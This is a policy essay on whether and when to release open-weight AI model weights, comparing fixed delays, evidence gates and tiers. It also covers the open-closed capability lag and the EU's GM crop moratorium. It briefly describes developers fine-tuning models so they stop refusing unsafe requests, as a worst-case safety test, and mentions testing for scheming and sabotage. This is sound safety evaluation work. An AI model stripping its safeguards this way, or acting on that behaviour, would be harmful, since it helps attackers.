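| λ = 4, μ = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In the second row, the first three months of delay add 0.35, the next three add 0.17, and the following six add only 0.12. Waiting forever would add less than 0.04 more. The last row shows a case Commey warns about. When defenders are slow and attackers are fast, even a year's delay achieves almost nothing.

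Faster repairs can help defenders more than a longer delay. If defenders in the second row worked twice as fast, a three-month delay would give them a 0.57 chance, compared with the 0.52 they get from doubling the delay to six months. Funding patching and giving early access to the people who maintain widely used software could therefore do more than a longer statutory delay. Commey suggests tying early access to concrete results, such as tested patches and the amount of open-source software they cover.

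The formula describes one representative group of defenders. It leaves out faulty patches and possible leaks by people with early access to the model. It also assumes that attackers find substitutes independently, although the release of a strong open-weight model would supply many attackers on the same day.

### Commey's comparison of four policies

Commey's full calculation counts the head start, the everyday benefits of access, misuse by amateurs and the permanent harm of releasing weights that nobody can recall. It compares four policies, including a fixed delay with early access for chosen defenders. The table shows each policy's score under the baseline assumptions (higher is better) and how often it scored best when Commey varied 13 of the inputs across 2,048 combinations.

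| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations where it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for chosen defenders, then open weights on a set date | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights immediately, with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Hosted or other controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights immediately, with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The fixed delay is narrowly the best policy in the baseline, but immediate release with safeguards is best in more of the combinations tested. Safeguards help even though users can remove them, because Commey assumes that some amateurs would not bother. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and attackers are slow to find substitutes. It was the best policy in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and in 38.2% in the highest.

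These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access came out best 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, almost as often as safeguarded release (33.4%). The assumed benefits of openness affected the ranking at least as much as how quickly attackers found substitutes.

Commey's calculation is even less useful for setting the length of the delay. The best window in the baseline is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns that it "should not be read as a recommendation". In some cases where attackers find substitutes much faster than defenders, the best window is either a few days or nearly two years, and neither is noticeably better than immediate release. Landolt and colleagues' 168 days is about a quarter of Commey's baseline figure. Both papers give good reasons for a head start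 under certain conditions, but neither is a sufficient basis for setting its length in a statute.

### Testing a legal period against the lag between models

The lag between closed and open models, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", is a more direct test of how long a delay is useful, because withholding a model's weights does little once an open model has matched its capabilities.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured this lag for cyberattacks in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models released that February. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched Claude Opus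 4.5, released in November 2025, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of these simulations. AISI also cautioned that the result does not show how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

Later that month, another open model was still well short of that jump. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

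GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index and finds a lag of 6 to 7 months. The gap may have widened a little after April, or the difference may only reflect the different tests used by Epoch AI and AISI.

The lag in general ability can be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of each open model's weights and the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score. For several leading open models, the lag is roughly two to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on December 1. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the overall gap at four to eight months.

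Suppose an American developer wants to publish the weights of the world's best cyber model and the law imposes a 12-month delay. If the lag is four to seven months, an equally capable model will be available to download by then. For the remaining five to eight months, the law mainly keeps the American weights from people who obey it. A three-month delay would end before the equal model arrived, so it would restrict attackers throughout, but it may not give defenders enough time.

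The limit is clearer if we assume that all attackers get an open substitute at the same time. If it arrives after five months and defenders again need six months on average, their chance of finishing first is 0.39 with a three-month delay and 0.57 with a five-month delay. A longer delay doesn't raise that chance.

A delay on weights would often apply to models that are not the best in the world, because the leading American companies mostly keep their weights private. Ergo scored 323 on the index Raschka used, and by then Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had been available for almost four weeks. A one-year delay on Ergo's weights would have held back a model with a lower general score than one anyone could already download. Defenders had also had access to a closed model at Ergo's level for 175 days, so they had a head start without any law. A general score does not rule out a special danger,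 but a regulator would need evidence of one to justify the delay.

The lag between releases is only a rough guide to when attackers get a usable substitute. Some may steal a model long before anyone publishes an equivalent. Others may be unable to run the models they can download. Commey points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors for Kimi K3.

If a legislature had to set one fixed delay for cyber risks today, four to six months would fit this evidence best. At Landolt and colleagues' rates, defenders with Mythos Preview take about ten weeks to ship a patch and users take another nine to install it, a little over four months in total. That fits within most of the current lag. A 12-month delay is hard to defend on these grounds, and 30 days, the length of the voluntary testing period in the June 2026 executive order, would give defenders only a 0.15 chance at the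 rates in the table's second row. But the best length could change quickly. AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months in about a year, so a delay that suited the models of 2025 could already be too long. A law could shorten the delay when a substitute appears, though it would then no longer be a simple fixed delay.

### A date also releases dangerous models

One objection to a fixed delay is that it lasts no longer for a dangerous model than for a harmless one. If tests in month 5 show that a model gives real help with building a weapon, a six-month delay still ends in month 6.

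Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues against automatic release for this reason. The company, which has published the weights of its own Inkling models, supports early access for defenders and compares Project Glasswing to the private disclosure of software flaws. Its proposed stages also include letting vetted defenders fine-tune the model and giving the public monitored access. It would take each step, including the release of weights, only when evidence about the model and society's defenses supports it. The company admits that it has not yet worked out what evidence is enough, how to measure society's readiness or what should stop the process.

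Supporters of a fixed delay can reply that refusing to release a model often achieves little after a few months. If another developer has published an equally dangerous model, attackers can use that one, and further waiting mostly keeps the withheld model from researchers and defenders. A known release date also gives software companies a reason to prepare.

This reply holds only to the extent that the delay matches the lag. If the legal period ends before an equal model is available, the release gives attackers something new. If it ends afterwards, the release adds little danger, but the last part of the wait was of little use. A delay about as long as the usual lag avoids the worst of both problems, unless a model is far ahead of the rest. Nobody can be sure that others will catch up with such a model on schedule, and its release would also do the most harm.

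The reply also depends on defenders being able to use the time. Software companies can send a patch to millions of computers in weeks, but vaccines and other defenses against a new pathogen can take much longer to develop and distribute. Neither Landolt and colleagues nor Commey estimates a head start against biological weapons, so their results are no reason to think that six months would be enough.

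Landolt and colleagues ask when a lab should release models that have passed its safety threshold but could still help attackers. They do not argue for releasing every model on a fixed date. A pure fixed delay has no safety threshold, so anyone who uses their argument to support one either needs somebody to pick out the most dangerous models first or has to accept that the rule will sometimes release one of them.

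## What waiting for evidence is worth

A rule that requires evidence of safety, unlike a fixed delay, can block a dangerous model while allowing the release of a harmless one. The case for such a rule has four premises: developers cannot take back released weights, models differ in how much danger their release adds, tests can detect the difference before release, and a regulator will act on the results.

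Publication is permanent, and models clearly differ. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that among the ten most downloaded open text models in mid-2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to danger, but a rule that treats all ten alike is bound to be too strict for some or too lenient for others. It is much less certain that tests can identify dangerous models and that regulators will act on the results.

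### Option value

Economists use the term option value for what a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible choice until more is known, or quasi-option value when they need to distinguish it from related ideas. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, introduced the concept independently.

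Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who build now can't restore the forest if it later proves valuable, but if they wait, they may learn its value and can still build. Henry proved that planners who treat today's average estimates as certain will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

Even so, waiting is not always right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, answered a critic who had confused option value with the whole case for waiting. Option value is never negative, but the costs of waiting can be larger. Arrow and Fisher had themselves written that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

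Option value also depends on the decision-maker learning something and being able to use it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the decision-maker's ignorance. Under a pure fixed delay, researchers might learn a great deal about a model in 12 months, but the developer may publish it at the end whatever they find, so the delay has no option value. Any benefit has to come from giving defenders a head start or postponing the harm.

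### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and nobody yet knows whether it is. If it is safe, releasing it is worth 30 now, or 25 after a year, because users lose a year of benefits. If it is dangerous, releasing it does 200 in harm now, or 100 after a year, because defenders have had time to prepare. These figures are invented, and the harm figures include permanent harm, which Commey counts separately as a one-time loss.

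A regulator that decides at one year whether a model's weights may be released would test the model first. Suppose the test misses 20% of dangerous models, and the regulator wrongly holds back a share f of the safe ones. A model held back is worth 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | | 0 |
| Release now | 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 200 | 7 |
| Fixed delay of one year | 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 | 12.5 |
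| Evidence gate at one year | 0.9 × 25 × (1 − f) − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 | 22.5(1 − f) − 2 |

The fixed delay is worth 5.5 more than immediate release. This advantage comes entirely from preparation, which reduces expected harm by 10, while the year without use loses 4.5 in benefit. If defenders achieved nothing during the year and a dangerous release still did 200 in harm, the fixed delay would be worth only 2.5, less than releasing now.

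A perfect test would raise the value of waiting from 12.5 to 22.5, an option value of 10. The imperfect test catches 80% of dangerous models, so it adds only 8. Wrongly holding back a share f of safe models then reduces the value by 22.5f. Requiring proof of safety beats the fixed delay only if 22.5f is less than 8, so f must be below about 36%.

More generally, let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, d the share of dangerous models that the regulator stops, C the cost of a dangerous release after the wait, and B the benefit of a safe one. The gate beats a fixed delay of the same length if

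f < dpC / ((1 − p)B)

This formula shows how much the limit on f depends on the premise that regulators will act. If political pressure led the regulator to release a quarter of the dangerous models its test had caught, d would fall from 80% to 60%, and the limit on f would fall from 36% to 27%.

The regulator's choice of pass mark also matters, because a stricter mark usually means missing fewer dangerous models but holding back more safe ones. A strict gate that misses 5% of dangerous models and holds 40% of safe ones is worth 13, while a lenient gate that misses 40% and holds 5% is worth 17.4. The lenient gate is worth more here because safe models are nine times as common as dangerous ones. The strict gate would be worth more if a dangerous release caused a loss of 1,000 after a year.

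How the rules rank depends heavily on the chance of danger. The next table varies only that chance, with f set at 20%.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Fixed delay | Evidence gate | Highest f at which the gate beats the fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.4 | 22.5 | 19.2 | 6.5% |
| 10% | 7 | 12.5 | 16 | 36% |
| 30% | −39 | −12.5 | 8 | No limit |

At 2%, immediate release is best. Even a gate with a perfect test would be worth only 24.5, so waiting is a mistake even though the option value is positive. At 30%, the fixed delay is worse than never releasing the model, and only the gate has a positive value.

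If the regulator wrongly holds 20% of safe models (f = 20%), the fixed delay is the best of the three rules only when the chance of danger is between about 5% and 6%. If the regulator wrongly holds half of them, that range widens to between 5% and 14%. The case for a fixed delay over a gate therefore depends heavily on how often regulators hold safe models by mistake.

The value of waiting for evidence depends just as much on how long a wrongful hold lasts. In the example, a wrongly held model is never released. If the regulator instead clears it a year later, when its release is still worth 20, the hold loses 5 in value instead of 25. With a 10% chance of danger, the gate is then better than the fixed delay no matter how common wrongful holds are.

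None of this shows how large the option value of a real hold would be. Economists have used the idea in environmental policy for 50 years, but few have measured it. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary benefits correctly. The same could be true of model weights.

### Learning before release and learning from it

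The example assumes that a regulator can learn about the danger while the weights stay private. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In dependent learning, only going ahead produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea floor. In such cases, the chance to learn is a reason to take at least part of the irreversible action.

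Economists disagree about whether society can learn about AI's risks by waiting or only by using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, objects that regulators may learn about harms only by watching people use the technology, which generally favors faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

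Gans's argument is a good one for hosted access but much weaker for open weights, which the developer can neither monitor nor recall. A developer can first collect much of the evidence from hosted use while keeping the option of withholding the weights.

Hosted use cannot fully show what people would do with the model if they could retrain it freely. Hosted fine-tuning narrows this gap. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, says that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of openness but also allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access. To investigate what hosted fine-tuning doesn't reveal, a developer can retrain the model as an attacker would before deciding whether to release it.

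### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, for more safety testing (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). It published the weights in August. OpenAI had set no threshold for GPT-2, but this time it had said beforehand that it would test the model against its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

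Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They also trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser, and separately to solve puzzles from hacking competitions.

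In biology, the retrained model beat o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI, by one point on one of four internal tests and trailed it on the other three. In outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The hacking training barely helped, and the model scored below o3. None of the models got through any of five simulated networks without hints.

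OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level, so these results were evidence about absolute danger. The decision also relied on a comparison with open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one model already available to download scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before retraining. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

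The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not retrain the rival models and so underestimated what attackers could do with them. But attackers with better data or tools might get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did. Some results had margins of error several points wide, about as large as gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek. Most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a weapon, so a high score is only indirect evidence of danger.

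Özcan and colleagues criticize the comparison with existing models as "a moving target" that OpenAI applied without outside oversight. Wallace and colleagues share part of this worry, warning that a series of open releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a high level of danger without any single release standing out. GPT-2's staged release had the same weakness, but in this case many companies can release the successive models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

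### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on July 15, 2026. The same day, it previewed a lighter model, Inkling-Small, whose weights would follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company released those weights 15 days later. This was a small, voluntary case of making release depend on evidence, although the company had not published a pass mark.

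Thinking Machines ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and skills, and gave four outside organizations early access. One of them, FAR.AI, tested whether the models would help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another, Apollo Research, tested for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, much as OpenAI had done, and found that these versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models could.

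Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model poses no risk of giving attackers significant help beyond what open-weight models already offer. A regulator could not check this from the card, because it reports the tests of dangerous capabilities only in words. It does give scores for refusing harmful requests, but those matter least for open weights.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in nearly the same words, although Inkling-Small needs less hardware than Inkling, a difference that capability tests do not measure. Its compressed version runs on a single high-end processor, while Inkling's needs at least four. Inkling-Small also does better than Inkling on several general tests, including one of software repair (80.2% against 77.6%). A model that adds no new capability can still give many more people access to an existing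 one. Thinking Machines says it considered this and found that neither model meaningfully broadened access, because models at least as strong in the dangerous areas were already available to download.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both released their models largely because similar ones were already public. The availability of similar models also weakens the case for a gate. In the worked example, suppose a substitute is already available and a dangerous release adds harm of only 20, whether it happens now or later. Immediate release is then worth 25 and the fixed delay 20.5. A gate beats the fixed delay only if f is below about 7%, and it cannot beat immediate release. A regulator could therefore first compare each model with those already public, let through any that are clearly behind, and spend its time on the few that are ahead. It would still need a limit on absolute danger, because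 otherwise developers could keep raising the baseline in small steps.

### How much a regulator could learn from such tests

The choice between the rules depends on what share of dangerous models tests miss and what share of safe ones regulators would hold back. The gpt-oss and Inkling tests don't measure either. Both companies released their models, so neither case can show a safe model being wrongly held back. A missed danger would also be hard to detect, since nobody can monitor private copies. Both were also fairly easy cases. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its models are not the most capable at the frontier and that its approach will have to change as they get closer to it.

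Stronger models are harder to prove safe. The machine learning professor David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary hearing in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). That month, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be "difficult or impossible".

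If Krueger is right, the burden of proof matters even more than it seemed. Tests can sometimes provide the evidence of danger that an objection rule requires, but no test can satisfy an evidence gate that requires proof of safety. Under such a gate, f would be close to 100% for the most capable models, far above the 36% limit in the example. A workable gate needs a more modest standard, such as a finding that skilled testers, with a stated budget and the freedom to retrain the model, could not get substantially more help from it than from public models.

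Even that standard leaves the regulator to decide how much testing is enough. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) lists as an open research problem how much information a required test must provide at minimum. Zhang adds that testers often don't make clear which attackers they have in mind. A test showing that a model's weights give a novice little help may not show what a trained team could do with them, and two developers who assume different attackers can reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

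The assumption that a regulator will act has hardly been tested, since OpenAI and Thinking Machines each judged their own model. Zhang finds that government bodies have recognized restrictions on open weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for imposing them. Many AI companies have published policies that commit them to specific safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, but it is also largely unknown how well those commitments would hold under commercial pressure.

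### Tiers and zones

Several proposals, including Thinking Machines' stages, add steps between private and public weights to avoid an all-or-nothing decision. Thinking Machines rejects automatic progression from one stage to the next, but it has not settled its criteria for advancing and plans to publish more detailed ones later.

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes tiers in which a model's openness is proportional to its demonstrated safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, published this voluntary framework in November 2026.

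| Proposal | Levels of access | What would allow more openness |
|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Open download for most models; download by verified researchers; use in a closed environment without the raw weights; possibly no safe tier for some models | Credible evidence that safeguards can control the risks |
| Thinking Machines | Hosted access for defenders; fine-tuning and research access for vetted users; monitored public access; open weights | Evidence about the model and about society's defenses |
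| Tse and colleagues | Green: full release of weights; yellow: restricted or staged release; red: release suspended | Lower risk, through better safeguards or a more resilient society |

All three are evidence gates, and none sets a date for releasing the weights regardless of the evidence. The middle levels matter because they let vetted researchers and companies use a wrongly held safe model while the public waits, so society loses only part of its value. In the worked example, the limit on f would rise from 36% to about 59% if a held model still provided 10 of its 25 points. But verified download is a risky middle level, because one leak from an approved user makes the weights public.

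The proposals are less specific about where one level ends and the next begins. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds. Tse and colleagues take their red lines from an earlier framework, but they would set the extra safety margin for open weights by an overall judgment, weighing a model's capabilities, its possible attackers and the settings where it will be used against society's ability to absorb the harm. They set a lower limit on risk for open weights than for hosted models, partly because estimates of the remaining risk are more uncertain when users can undo the safeguards.

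Under this approach, the same model can be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next, without any change to its weights, because hospitals have patched their systems or DNA suppliers have begun to screen orders. A gate can sensibly take account of this preparation, which a fixed delay only assumes. But it is strange to ask a developer to prove that the preparation has happened, because a company can test its own model, but a government is far better placed to know how many hospitals have installed a patch. If a law places the whole burden of proof on the developer, a model could stay on hold for lack of evidence that only the state can collect.

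Tse and colleagues cite the August 2026 release of GLM-5.3 as a practical example of choosing the right channel. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened hosted access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. But Epoch AI used this model to build working attacks on Firefox. Z.ai published no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether its evaluations missed this ability or the company knew of it and judged the release acceptable.

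The rules differ most in practice for red-zone models. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of such a model "pending re-evaluation" but set no date for it, so a model could stay in the red zone for years without anyone deciding that it should.

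## How a demand for evidence can become a ban

An evidence gate becomes a ban in practice if the regulator never grants a permit, even though no law forbids publication. Legislators who want a ban can vote for one openly. The worry is that they will create a gate expecting safe models to pass, and none will. In the worked example, such a gate is worth 0, compared with 12.5 for a one-year fixed delay.

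### Standards that no developer can meet

A legislature might require developers to prove that nobody could seriously misuse their model, but testing cannot prove this. Suppose testers try n times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million failed attempts, and an attacker who made a million attempts could still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that attackers will use the same methods as the testers.

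Other conditions are impossible for an open release to meet because they assume that the developer still controls the model. If a regulator required the tracing and shutdown plans in the Center for AI Policy's draft bill, no open release could qualify, however harmless the model.

Requirements can also change faster than developers can meet them. Regulators have good reason to demand harder tests as models improve. But if the tests take eight months to complete and the regulator replaces them every six, a developer never finishes the current set. The regulator can avoid this by judging each application under the rules in force when the developer filed it.

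A fixed threshold can cause a similar problem because models outgrow it. If a developer quadruples its training computation every year, its models will go from one-tenth of the legal threshold to above it in about 20 months. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Meta used nearly four times that many to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024.

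A permit requirement could even take effect before the regulator has written the criteria for a permit. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) describe how long American rulemaking can take. The White House budget office can spend up to 90 days reviewing a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office can then take another 90 days to review the final version. That adds up to seven or eight months, not counting time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Collecting standard information from ten or more companies requires a separate approval. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

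In AISI's cyber tests, open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. If a regulator followed the full procedure for every generation of models, it could therefore still be writing criteria for models that others had already matched. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from budget-office review and public comment. The exemption would save months, but developers would lose a chance to point out that a proposed criterion is impossible to meet.

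A regulator may reasonably want evidence that becomes available only after release, such as how often people misuse the open weights or how well companies cope with the resulting attacks. Before release, developers can offer tests of retrained versions and the record of earlier open models. But the further a model is ahead of those earlier models, the less their record shows about it. A regulator that insists on real-world evidence would therefore find it hardest to approve the most advanced models.

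### Too few reviewers, and the blame they face

A regulator can also block releases without refusing any application. Suppose an office receives 20 applications a year and can review eight. After three years, 36 applications are waiting, and a new applicant would wait four and a half years. That would usually amount to a refusal, because few developers would still want to publish a model that old. American reviews of new chemicals have also had backlogs.

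More staff would not help if officials had reasons to avoid approving anything. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has studied these reasons at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. His paper *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) treats approval as a decision about when to stop waiting. The agency learns more the longer it studies a drug, and approving a harmful drug is a public mistake that it cannot easily undo. Waiting hurts the agency mainly when somebody complains about the delay.

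Carpenter's model predicts that the FDA will approve drugs faster when they treat diseases with wealthy patient groups and a lot of press coverage. Approval times between 1977 and 2000 fit that prediction. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues more broadly that the FDA acts to protect its reputation. Part of that reputation came from FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States.

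Regulators are blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a beneficial one. Victims of a harmful drug can testify before Congress, but patients who would have survived if a drug had been approved earlier usually cannot be identified. In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize approvals but had never investigated a failure to approve a drug.

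This lopsidedness is probably worse for open weights. People might trace a major cyberattack to a particular published model, but a small hospital would rarely know that it had lost the use of a model still on hold. An official who approves the wrong weights also cannot correct the mistake, whereas the FDA can take a drug off the market.

But Carpenter's account also allows for quick approvals, because officials respond to whoever can damage their reputation. The AI industry is well organized. In July 2026, as the Trump administration considered limits on open-weight models, Nvidia put together an open letter opposing them. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed days later, after their absence had drawn attention. A regulator under this kind of pressure might approve models from well-connected companies quickly and leave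 a university's application waiting.

### Telling a ban from a justified refusal

Developers have an interest in calling any strict rule a ban. Masnick makes that charge against Anthropic. Its leaders said they opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick thinks they wanted to ban everything that makes those models good. Outsiders can check whether a rule works as a ban by looking at the regulator's approval rate, its published reasons and the evidence it says it would accept.

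The approval rate has to include pending applications. Suppose developers file 40 applications, and the regulator approves two, refuses one and leaves 37 pending. It has approved two-thirds of the applications it decided but only 5% of those it received. Even a rate of zero does not prove that the refusals were wrong, because every model might have been dangerous. A high rate can also mislead if developers with little hope of approval have stopped applying. If people have used comparable models released elsewhere for a year without serious harm, the refusals probably went too far.

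To justify a refusal, a regulator should identify the danger, the attackers it has in mind, the test results and what the model adds to models already public. Outsiders can then check whether the regulator treats similar models alike. Some details about weapons will have to stay secret, but if the regulator repeatedly cites "insufficient information" without naming what is missing, developers can't tell what to provide.

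A demand for evidence becomes a ban when no result would lead the regulator to approve the model. The most revealing way to check for this is to ask the regulator to describe, in advance, a result that would be enough. If it can and the model falls short, the refusal is justified and the developer knows what to improve. Given Krueger's view that current tests cannot show a system to be safe, a regulator might have to admit that no result would be enough for the most capable models. The legislature could then decide openly whether to prohibit them.

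### Open models behind the frontier

A regulator could approve most applications, with good reasons, and still keep every open model behind the best closed ones. Ben Brooks, formerly head of public policy at Stability AI, objects to holding open models back like this in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Brooks notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than closed models, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later. Around the same time, Meta delayed its largest open model and cited new safety concerns as a reason to withhold its most capable models.

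Brooks argues that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while those at the frontier may be unfamiliar. If uncertainty alone can justify holding back a model, open models can be released only after the frontier has moved past them. Licensing and liability rules widen the gap between open and closed models, because closed developers keep control of their models and so can comply more easily. Everyone else then has to rent the best AI from a few companies, which Brooks calls "digital feudalism".

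Brooks would permit powerful open models by default. Regulators could restrict one only with reasonably confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. Brooks would accept a requirement that developers get outside evaluations before release, share them with bodies such as CAISI, and provide a written justification. Brooks therefore disagrees with a rule requiring proof of safety mainly over what should happen when the tests are inconclusive.

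Some of Brooks's evidence is out of date. Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but a year later Epoch AI was building working attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3. Brooks also notes that nobody would accept limits on groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm, but a government can usually tighten rules on those after a mistake. Defenders need the head start that a gap of a few months between closed and open models gives them. The fear of feudalism would be much more convincing if the gap were several years.

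Supporters of a gate can add that a refusal should last as long as the danger does. If a model gives real help with making a pathogen and no vaccine exists, its release could be as harmful in year five as in year one. In that case, a long hold doesn't mean the regulator has failed. But marginal risk can fall over time, so the regulator would have to keep checking whether its reasons for refusing still apply.

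### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops for years without passing a law against them. Companies that wanted to sell a new crop had to submit a risk assessment. One country's authority reviewed it first, and if other member states objected, the decision went to the European Commission and to votes among the members. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would try to block new approvals until the EU adopted rules on labeling and tracing these crops. Together they had enough votes to prevent the majority needed for approval.

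In *European Communities*, Howse and Horn describe the halt as a political decision to stop approvals until members could agree on a stricter system. No institution formally adopted it. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the halt applied to every pending application, and the five countries, the Commission or both kept it going through action or inaction. Applicants could do little about it, because better evidence about a crop would not have supplied the missing EU rules.

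The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all exported genetically modified crops, brought complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. The relevant agreement lets countries protect health and the environment but requires them to complete approval procedures without "undue delay". The European side denied that there was a moratorium and argued that each delay had its own explanation, such as a need for more information or new scientific findings. It also cited the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms, which generally allows 270 days for a decision but lets regulators extend that by requesting more information.

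The panel's report, issued on September 29, 2006, found that a general de facto moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay, including in the procedures for 24 of the 27 products at issue, according to the WTO's summary (2006). The moratorium lasted longer than that. August 2003 is when the WTO set up the panel, and the EU's next approval, for a type of sweet corn, came in May 2004. The complainants dated the start to October 1998, which would make the halt about five and a half years long.

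The ruling was narrow and did not find that the EU had been wrong to worry. *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a summary of the interim version, notes that nobody had questioned Europe's right to consider the risks. The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to postpone decisions and rejected the other claims against it. GMWatch's *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues* reports that the panel did not decide whether genetically modified products are safe in general, or whether they are "like" conventional ones. Howse and Horn add that the panel declined to consider the Cartagena Protocol or the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators may act before the science is certain.

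The panel also did not rule out every moratorium. The Oakland Institute, an advocacy group, argues in its briefing *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* that one might still be justified in some circumstances. *Panel Report on EU-Biotech*, a post on a trade-law blog, calls the panel's report "politically savvy but legally ambivalent" and objects that a moratorium is a ban whether or not anyone formally adopts it.

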